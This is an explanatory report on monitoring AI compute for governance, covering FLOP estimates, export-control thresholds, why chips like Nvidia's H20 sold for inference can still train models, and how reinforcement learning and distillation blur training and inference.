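# Monitoring AI Compute by Chip Type, Workload or Cumulative Training Compute

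## What compute monitoring tries to measure

Compute monitoring means tracking the hardware used for artificial intelligence, and what its operators do with it, in order to know who is building powerful AI models. "Compute" is short for computing power, and can refer to either the machines or the amount of calculation they perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why monitoring it appeals to governments. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop someone from getting them, while data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can easily copy and share.

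### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

Training is the computation that changes a model's parameters. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each token in a very large body of text while a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Developers then refine the model, which may involve fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples or using reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

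Inference is running the model with its parameters fixed, such as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. But a popular service gives many answers, and the total computation for inference can exceed the total for training by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

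### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a model's arithmetic. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations that hardware performs each second. The two are easy to confuse in a legal text, where both appear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

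Two rules of thumb turn the size of a model into a number of operations. For a model with N parameters:

- training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP
- inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token

For a model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which a token goes through the model, takes about 2N operations because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Inference uses only forward passes. Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error in the model's prediction and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered that error. At each layer, this involves two calculations, each about the size of the forward pass's: one for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations, which brings the total to about 6N, so training on a token takes about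 three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴, about 60 billion times less. Total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed 3D tokens, which is 60 trillion in this case. A service with 100 million users, each accounting for 2,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in 300 days.

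Both formulas are approximations. They leave out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, and they need adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, counts only the parameters each token uses.

Epoch AI also works from the other end, from the hardware:

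FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs spread over many chips typically achieve 30 to 50 percent. The developer of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming 30 percent utilization, the training run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

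Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization. An outside monitor can seldom do this, because a developer can keep N and D private, while chips, buildings and electricity leave traces. Estimates based on hardware are less precise. Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 from secondhand reports about hardware and duration, and it puts such estimates in a category where the true figure may be about 30 times higher or lower.

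### Why the hardware is hard to hide

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described a training run that Epoch AI estimates used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, could repeat that run in about five hours at 40 percent utilization.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if its fitted trend continues. At the same 40 percent utilization, a single H100 would need 8,000 years to train a frontier model of this scale, so a developer needs about 29,000 of them to finish in a hundred days. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that using older or general-purpose chips for the same work would cost tens to thousands of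 times more.

Housing that many chips takes a large building with a lot of power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest as of November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds such sites from company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and estimates their power partly from visible cooling equipment.

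The chips can also be traced before they reach a building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that five US companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable with more work, but they estimate that roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for, enough for several very large hidden clusters.

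### What a rule can measure

Existing and proposed rules attach to different points between the chip and the finished model.

Chip type is the simplest thing to monitor. In January 2026 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 that fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth.

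A capacity threshold applies to the combined performance of many chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that the Bureau issued in November 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for a data center that gives companies based in China, among other places, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

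Workload is what the chips are doing. For example, the new license requirement in the same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops run.

Cumulative training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

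One alternative is to measure inference compute, the FLOP used to run models. A rule might require a report from any company whose inference exceeds a set number of FLOP per month. Such a rule would be new. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that current instruments were built around training and typically include no assumptions about inference.

The two thresholds just given show how these quantities are related. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824, so 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s. Together they have a peak rate of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that year, just under the EU's threshold for a single model. Chips determine capacity, and capacity multiplied by time and utilization bounds the FLOP. The workload is a separate fact, because it describes what the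 FLOP were used for. If the operator spent half the year using the cluster to answer customers' questions, only half the total went to training.

This last link is the weak one for outside observers, because large developers do both kinds of work at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100), mostly in other companies' data centers. Roughly half of its compute that year went to inference and half to research and development, which includes training. An observer could not have worked out that split from the size of the fleet. An upper limit on one site's compute also doesn't establish an upper limit for one model. A site can run many jobs for several customers, and a developer can add to a model's total by using another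 site or training for longer.

### What the monitoring is for

Which link to watch depends on what the rule is meant to achieve, and governments and treaty drafters have at least three different aims.

One purpose is to deny hardware to a rival. Export controls take effect at the sale, before the chips have been used, so the exporter needs a test it can apply to the product itself. Chip type suits this well. The distinction between training and inference also matters less here, since the stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule is to keep certain foreign companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. It still matters for exceptions like the one for recommender systems, which require someone to find out what the customer is doing with the chips.

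Another aim is to decide which developers should have to do safety work. Chip type is almost useless for this, because the same H100 can run a shopping recommender or train a frontier model. Cumulative training compute is much more useful, and developers can calculate it before training starts from the number of parameters and training tokens. Heim and Koessler argue that a training compute threshold should serve as an initial filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify a regulator and evaluate the model, and the evaluations, rather than the FLOP count, would determine what precautions the model needs. Some mistakes are acceptable in an initial filter, since a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has only done some unnecessary testing.

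Verifying a treaty is harder, because each party has to allow for the possibility that another is cheating, and self-reported figures are weak evidence of compliance. Several groups have drafted international agreements to halt or limit the most powerful AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would forbid training above a fixed total, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Yet compute rules have so far relied on self-reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the arrangements in the EU, the UK and the United States (where President Trump has since revoked the relevant order) and found that none included an independent technical means of checking the figures. A measure that works tolerably for safety duties can therefore be inadequate for a treaty, even if both use the same FLOP threshold.

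Capacity is easier for an outsider to check, at least at big sites, but the treaty's inspectors still have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based tools for answering such questions and found that the ones treaties need most, such as meters built into the chip and cryptographic proofs of what a training run consisted of, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip meters, and that it would then take another four years before enough of the world's chips carried them.

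## What an inference chip is, and why it can train a model

An inference chip is one that its maker designed or marketed chiefly for running finished models. Many inference chips can also train a model, though often more slowly or at greater cost, so inspectors who counted only the chips sold for training would miss others that can do it. The inference chips that can't train a model lack something specific that training requires.

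The meaning of "inference chip" has also changed over time. An older CSET report described GPUs as mostly training chips and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure) as mostly inference chips. GPUs are now used for both, and the best-known inference chip in the export-control debate, Nvidia's H20, is a GPU of the same generation as the H100.

### Five properties of a chip

Five properties determine how well a chip suits either job:

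- arithmetic rate, the peak number of operations per second
- memory capacity, the amount of data the chip's main memory holds
- memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between that memory and the arithmetic circuits
- links, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips
- number formats, the lengths of number, in bits, that the circuits can multiply (shorter numbers are faster and take less memory, but are less exact)

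Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, to stay under US export limits. It differs from the H100 mainly in the first property.

| Property | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate, 16-bit | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 148 trillion FLOP/s |
| Arithmetic rate, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 296 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
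| Links within a server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Shortest number format | 8 bits | 8 bits |

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure in the table. The higher number assumes "sparsity", a mode that saves work when at least two of every four values are zero. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, halve such figures because language models in use do not run in that mode. The H20 figures in the table are already the ordinary, "dense" rates.

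### Why generating text depends on memory bandwidth

A chip can only do arithmetic on data that has reached its circuits. The roofline model, a standard tool for analyzing computer performance, expresses this as a limit:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte read)

The last term is the workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads from memory. Dividing a chip's peak rate by its bandwidth gives its ridge point, the intensity at which the two limits meet. Below the ridge point, the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the ridge point for 8-bit arithmetic at about 590 FLOP per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20.

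Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can read a block of parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens, and speed is usually limited by arithmetic. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token, and these reads usually limit the speed.

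A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads all 70 GB and performs 140 billion operations, or two per byte. Memory bandwidth limits an H100 to about 48 tokens per second, which uses 0.3 percent of its arithmetic rate. An H20 can reach 57 tokens per second, even though its arithmetic rate is less than a sixth of the H100's. The H100 is faster at processing a 10,000-token prompt, which would take it 0.7 seconds at peak rates, compared with 4.7 seconds for the H20.

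IFP, a think tank that favors tighter export controls, says the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is also almost exactly 20 percent higher, so this is best read as a claim about decode.

Operators use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by batching, which means generating tokens for many users each time the chip reads the parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an H100 would need about 295 simultaneous users to reach its ridge point, and an H20 would need 37. Both would need more in practice because they must also read each user's stored context.

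Mixture-of-experts models make batching harder. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of this kind, divides much of its network into groups of 256 experts and sends each token through only eight experts in each group, so each expert receives on average 1/32 of the tokens. Yuan and Long calculate that a server with eight H100s generating text with R1 uses about 0.6 percent of its arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's own service, which spreads the experts over 144 chips and serves thousands of users, uses 20 to 25 percent.

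These figures explain the H20's design. A chip maker can remove most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity and the chip will still generate text well, as long as its memory remains fast. Training is more like prefill, because the developer already has the text and the chips can process many tokens in parallel. As a result, arithmetic capacity usually limits the speed of training, so a chip with less of it trains more slowly.

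### What happens in a training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass on a batch of text. Most of the work in each layer is one matrix multiplication, Y = XW, where X holds the layer's inputs, W its parameters and Y its outputs. Inference performs the same multiplication.

The backward pass needs two products for each layer. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to Y, meaning how much the error would change if each number in Y changed slightly. The products are:

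- XᵀG, the gradient for the layer's parameters
- GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer's inputs, which goes back to the previous layer

The superscript T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Both calculations are ordinary matrix multiplications, like XW in the forward pass. A programmable chip that can calculate XW quickly can also calculate these quickly, so a chipmaker can't easily remove the ability to train from the arithmetic circuits without also damaging inference.

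The third stage is gradient exchange. Different groups of chips have processed different text, so they have to average their gradients before updating the model. Chips also communicate during the two passes if a layer is spread over several of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s in which the eight chips of each server share the work of a layer, communicating over links that carry 1.8 TB/s.

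The last step is the optimizer update, which changes the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v). It subtracts from each parameter an amount proportional to m/√v. The update takes a handful of operations per parameter, while the rest of the training step takes six per parameter for every token in the batch. But the chip has to read and rewrite all the stored averages, which causes a burst of memory traffic that a monitor might recognize.

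### What training needs in addition

The largest extra requirement is memory. Common mixed-precision training, which does most arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps a more exact copy of the model, takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages

A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 TB for this, compared with 100 GB to store its parameters for 8-bit inference. No single H100 or H20 can hold that much, but 20 H100s or 17 H20s can, so developers split the data between chips, which is called sharding. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the training code that the Chinese company Tencent published for its model Hunyuan-Large, and found that the code shards the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Sharding adds communication,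 because a chip has to fetch the pieces it doesn't hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, estimates this overhead at roughly 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs.

The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The product XᵀG requires X, so the chips can't discard each layer's inputs as they could in inference. They can save space by discarding some activations and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating everything would mean a second forward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Recalculating only carefully chosen activations adds much less. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a paper on training at ByteDance, reports that selective recalculation cut activation memory by 46 and 57 percent in two models, while training performance changed by less than 0.5 percent.

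Slow links are harder to work around. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that even on good hardware, scattering a job at random over a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion. One remedy is to communicate less often. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, describes a method in which each group of chips updates its own copy of the model several times before the groups combine their results. Ant reports a speed-up of up to 66 percent over a conventional method. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and Ant had to add a procedure that excludes groups with abnormal updates to suppress sudden rises in the error.

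Precision is the last requirement. An optimizer update often changes a parameter by a very small fraction. BF16, the 16-bit format most common in training, holds only two to three decimal digits, so adding one part in ten thousand to a BF16 number leaves it unchanged. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small changes. The matrix multiplications, which are nearly all of the work, can use shorter numbers. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports training a 16-billion-parameter model twice on 200 billion tokens, once in BF16 and once with an 8-bit method, with nearly indistinguishable error curves. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes a four-bit method for chips of the H100's generation, which lack four-bit arithmetic circuits. Its experiments with a 671-billion-parameter model measured speed and memory use, which is weaker evidence than a finished model would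 be.

The H20 hardly needs these remedies more than the H100 does. It has more memory and the same links within a server, and it supports the same number formats. Its only disadvantage is slower arithmetic, which an operator can offset by training for longer or using more chips.

### How much slower the H20 is

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, on 10,000 chips at 40 percent utilization:

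- H100: 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 29 days
- H20: 10,000 × 148 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 196 days

The developer could also finish in 29 days with about 67,000 H20s. At IFP's estimate of $12,000 per chip, they would cost around $800 million, which is a lot of money but an amount a large technology company could afford. In April 2025, IFP estimated that China already had roughly a million H20s. A tenth of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 196 days if one operator could gather them and connect them well.

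The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and published results vary around it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56 percent on a cluster of only 128 H100s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 on H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 37 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 19 percent of its 8-bit peak, so a utilization figure means little without the number format. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300. At 21 percent, the H100s would take 56 days and the H20s just over a year.

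Assuming equal utilization probably underestimates the H20's performance. ByteDance's engineers trained the same mixture-of-experts model on 32 H800s (an earlier version of the H100 for China), 32 H20s and 32 A100s, and found that chips with higher arithmetic rates had lower utilization. Under the roofline model, this happens because some parts of training, such as sorting tokens between experts, depend on memory bandwidth and take up a larger share of the time on a chip that finishes its multiplications quickly. At 60 percent utilization, the H20s would finish the run in 130 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic would shorten it further.

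### Models trained on chips sold for inference

ByteDance's test is direct evidence that the H20 can run every part of a training step with software written for large-scale training. But it was a speed test on a small cluster and did not produce a new model.

The most cited case of a finished model is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. Gupta and colleagues concluded from the published instructions, which name the H20, that Tencent trained the model on that chip. They also checked the code, which uses an Nvidia communication library, the BF16 format and a direct connection between chips that Nvidia restricts to its data-center products. These features rule out AMD's chips, older Nvidia designs and gaming cards, but are consistent with both the H20 and the H100. IFP points out that the instructions naming the H20 cover only fine-tuning. So there is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s,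 but it is plausible and unproven that Tencent also used them for pre-training, which is a much larger job. IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s could have supplied the model's reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four to nine months.

Ant Group offers better evidence on pre-training, although it does not name its chips. It pre-trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware. One of them, "device E", has a peak of 147 trillion FLOP/s, 96 GB of memory and support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which matches the H20 almost exactly. Ant doesn't specify how much of the work device E did. The whole run took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at six operations per token for each of the 28.8 billion parameters used to process it.

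Ant's results also suggest that training on slower hardware need not cost more. Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on its fastest chips, whose specifications match the H100's, and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, a saving of 20 percent. But small numerical differences between kinds of chip built up over a long run and could change the outcome, so Ant's engineers had to check that basic operations gave consistent results on each platform.

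The division between inference and training chips is even weaker in other chip families. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, could only do inference, but Google designed the second generation for training as well. In 2025 Google presented its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, as a chip for the age of inference. Yuan and Long list its peak as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and take its 16-bit rate to be half that, or 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit rate. Its ridge point, 626, is also slightly higher than the H100's. By these measures, Ironwood is better equipped for training than the H100.

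Amazon sells two lines of AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. The first-generation Trainium and second-generation Inferentia use the same processor core, and Amazon also offers Trainium for inference. Huawei's Ascend chips can also handle both training and inference. China Telecom's *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes training language models on a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, and Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a large model on them. The strongest Chinese candidate IFP found to replace the H20 for inference was also an Ascend chip, the 910C.

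### Chips that cannot practically train a large model

Some chips are specialized enough that an inspector can learn something from the label "inference chip". The clearest example is a chip with a model's parameters built permanently into its circuits. It can run the forward pass of that one model, but an optimizer can't change the built-in parameters. At most, a developer could train a small set of additional parameters kept in ordinary memory. The chip could still help train a different model by generating text for that model to learn from.

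Very low precision is a weaker barrier. A chip that only multiplies 8-bit integers, like Google's first TPU, cannot directly represent the wide range of sizes that gradients take. Software can build longer numbers out of short ones, but multiplying two 16-bit integers this way takes about four 8-bit multiplications plus some additions. A developer could also run the optimizer update on an ordinary processor. Training this way would be slow and awkward, and a developer with access to an H20 would have no reason to try it.

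Chips with very little memory can still do arithmetic quickly. The Groq LPU, an inference chip, keeps all its data in 0.23 GB of very fast on-chip memory. Yuan and Long's figures imply an arithmetic rate of about 188 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, higher than the H20's. But at 16 bytes per parameter, the data held in memory to train a 671-billion-parameter model would fill about 47,000 Groq chips, compared with 112 H20s, not counting activations. Together, those 47,000 chips would have nearly the arithmetic rate of 9,000 H100s, so the difficulty would be spreading one training step over so many small memories and keeping them all supplied with data, rather than doing the arithmetic.

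A small on-chip memory doesn't always prevent training. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 GB of on-chip memory, which is too little to hold the data needed to train a large model. Cerebras stores the parameters in separate memory units, sends them to the wafer one layer at a time, and has trained language models this way. An inspector would therefore need to know what is connected to the chip.

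The Skymizer HTX-301 has the opposite balance. Yuan and Long's paper, which promotes the product, describes it as a chip for decode with a lot of cheap memory and little arithmetic. A card with eight of the chips holds 512 GB, performs about 29 trillion FLOP/s and costs around $19,000 as a working system. Matching the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 336,000 cards. The cards would cost $6.4 billion, compared with about $440 million for the H100 servers at the price Yuan and Long give. They would draw 110 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s alone. This comparison assumes that the cards could run a backward pass and communicate fast enough to reach the same utilization, which is doubtful for a product built to answer questions for a few users. A developer might fine-tune a small model on such hardware, but training a frontier model on it would be impractical.

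### Whether specialization could make the label informative

Hardware trends give a technical reason to expect more chips of this kind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) finds that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. If these trends continued, the arithmetic rate would grow about fivefold in the time that bandwidth doubled. General-purpose chips would then have more and more unused arithmetic capacity during decode, and a chip maker could save money by leaving that capacity out.

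Buyers have a reason to prefer chips that can train models as well as run them. Demand for chatbots rises and falls over the day, and an operator with such chips can use them for training at night. Similarly, Ant says it wants software that moves training and inference between different chips because its fastest ones are in heavy demand for serving users at peak times. Reinforcement learning strengthens the preference for chips that can do both, because it combines training with a great deal of inference.

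Chip makers are trying to serve both interests with their recent product lines. In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs as two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. An inspector could not rely on these names to tell which chip can train a model, because they describe the job each chip does most efficiently. The 8i would be useless for training only if it lacked the arithmetic, memory, links or number formats that a training step needs. Huawei divided the work differently in September 2025, when it announced the Ascend 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for decode and training.

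## Training work that consists mostly of inference

Developers increasingly use inference to train models, even though chip makers may sell separate products for training and inference. Almost all operations in pre-training are part of forward or backward passes over existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the text through inference.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

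Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop with four timed stages:

1. Generation: the current model makes several attempts at each task in a batch. Each attempt is a rollout. It may be a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, or a long series of turns in which the model runs code or searches the web and reads the results.
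2. Scoring: a program checks each rollout, for example by running tests on the code, or another model grades it.
3. Update: chips run forward and backward passes over the rollouts and change the parameters.
4. Copying: the new parameters go to the chips that generate, and the loop starts again.

The update relies on comparing rollouts with each other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, treats all attempts at one task as a group and calculates an "advantage" for each:

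advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts at a math problem succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The update therefore makes outputs like the successes more likely and outputs like the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rollouts use compute but provide no training signal.

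In the simplest systems, the stages run one at a time, so everything else waits for the slowest rollout. Asynchronous systems run generation and updates at the same time, but the model then learns from rollouts produced by slightly older parameters. The company Reflection trained its Beam model this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 110,000 rollouts running at once and parameter updates that took 12 seconds to reach the generating chips. The model's parameters could change partway through a long rollout.

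### How much of the work is generation

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for 2/(2 + 6), or 25 percent, of the FLOP. If the developer trains on only a tenth of the rollouts, ten tokens are generated for each one used in training. Generation then takes 20N FLOP for every 6N of training, and its share rises to 77 percent.

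Generation's share of chip time is larger because utilization is lower during decode. For illustration, the last column below assumes 10 percent utilization for generation and 40 percent for updates.

| Rollouts generated per rollout trained on | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% |
| 5.7 | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 77% | 93% |

The middle row shows an extreme case measured in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with a method that keeps generating rollouts until it has enough groups with mixed scores. In some steps, the method produced up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch needed.

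Other factors can raise the inference share. Some methods also run a reference model or a reward model over each rollout, as *Jet-RL* (2026) describes. One such model of the same size adds 2N FLOP of inference per token, which raises the inference share from 25 to 40 percent. Utilization also drops sharply near the end of a batch, when only a few long rollouts are still running. *BatchGen* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20s, found that these last rollouts accounted for 30 to 80 percent of generation time, with at most one active rollout for every two chips.

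Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49 percent of the time in each step on one set of tasks and 58 percent on a version with longer reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70, 85 and over 90 percent. The share is lower when other work is slow. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) profiles a software-engineering run in which generation took 54 percent of the time, updates took 23 percent and setting up the test environments took 15 percent.

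When separate chips handle generation and updates, the share assigned to generation is another measure of how much of the work is inference. Reflection used up to 1,920 GPUs for updates and 8,576 for generation, so 82 percent of the GPUs were doing inference. *RollArt* reports a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs at Alibaba, with five generating GPUs for every training GPU.

### Synthetic data and distillation

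Synthetic data is training data that a model generates for another model or for a later version of itself. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer might generate many proofs and programs with a reasoning model, test them with a checker, and add the best to the next model's pre-training data.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In the simplest version, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, each token takes 20 FLOP per student parameter to write and 6 to train on, so inference is again 77 percent of the total. That share is smaller if the student trains on the text more than once. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) prepared their model for reinforcement learning with three passes over 38,374 examples from GLM-5.2, another developer's model.

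On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning. The student generates text, and the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given each possible next token at every point in that text. The student then trains to match those probabilities. Reflection used this method to merge two specialized versions of Beam into one. When the student and teacher are the same size, generation and scoring each take 2N operations per token and the update takes 6N, so inference makes up 40 percent of the arithmetic.

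Inference can take up a far larger share of training compute. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one. Scoring eight sets of suggestions for a single problem requires the larger model to write 1,024 answers and a judge model to grade each one. Nearly all the compute in this training run goes into running a large model whose parameters never change.

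Synthetic data generation differs from reinforcement learning in when the inference must happen. In reinforcement learning, the chips generating rollouts need fresh parameters throughout the run, so they must stay connected to the chips doing the updates. A developer can produce synthetic data months before the training run, in another country, and then send only the text.

### Fleets that mix chips and chips that switch roles

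Generation mostly needs memory bandwidth and updates need arithmetic, so developers can save money by running each on a different type of chip. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) compared three fleets with about the same rental cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed fleet, which generated on the H20s and updated on the H800s, finished 1.49 to 2.67 times faster than the others on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

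Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens as the H800, while the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many as the H20. At the comparison's rental prices ($1.85 and $5.28 an hour), one H20 therefore generated text at about 95 percent of an H800's speed but trained at 11 percent. One would expect 15 percent for training from the chips' peak arithmetic rates, so the H20 did somewhat worse in this comparison than in ByteDance's test.

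The H20 loses much of its advantage in generation when the model must process a lot of input. In a game with many turns, the model keeps processing new observations, which is prefill and depends on arithmetic. *RollArt* compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same. On the game, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On math problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. One H20 was therefore worth as little as 0.18 of an H800 on the game and 0.42 to 0.68 on the math problems.

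Much weaker chips can also help generate rollouts. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used a pool of H800s and two other types of chip. One of the two, the BI-V150, has less than a tenth of the H800's arithmetic rate and costs $0.22 an hour. Adding such cheap chips increased the pool's total output, while adding chips with fast memory helped the longest rollouts finish sooner.

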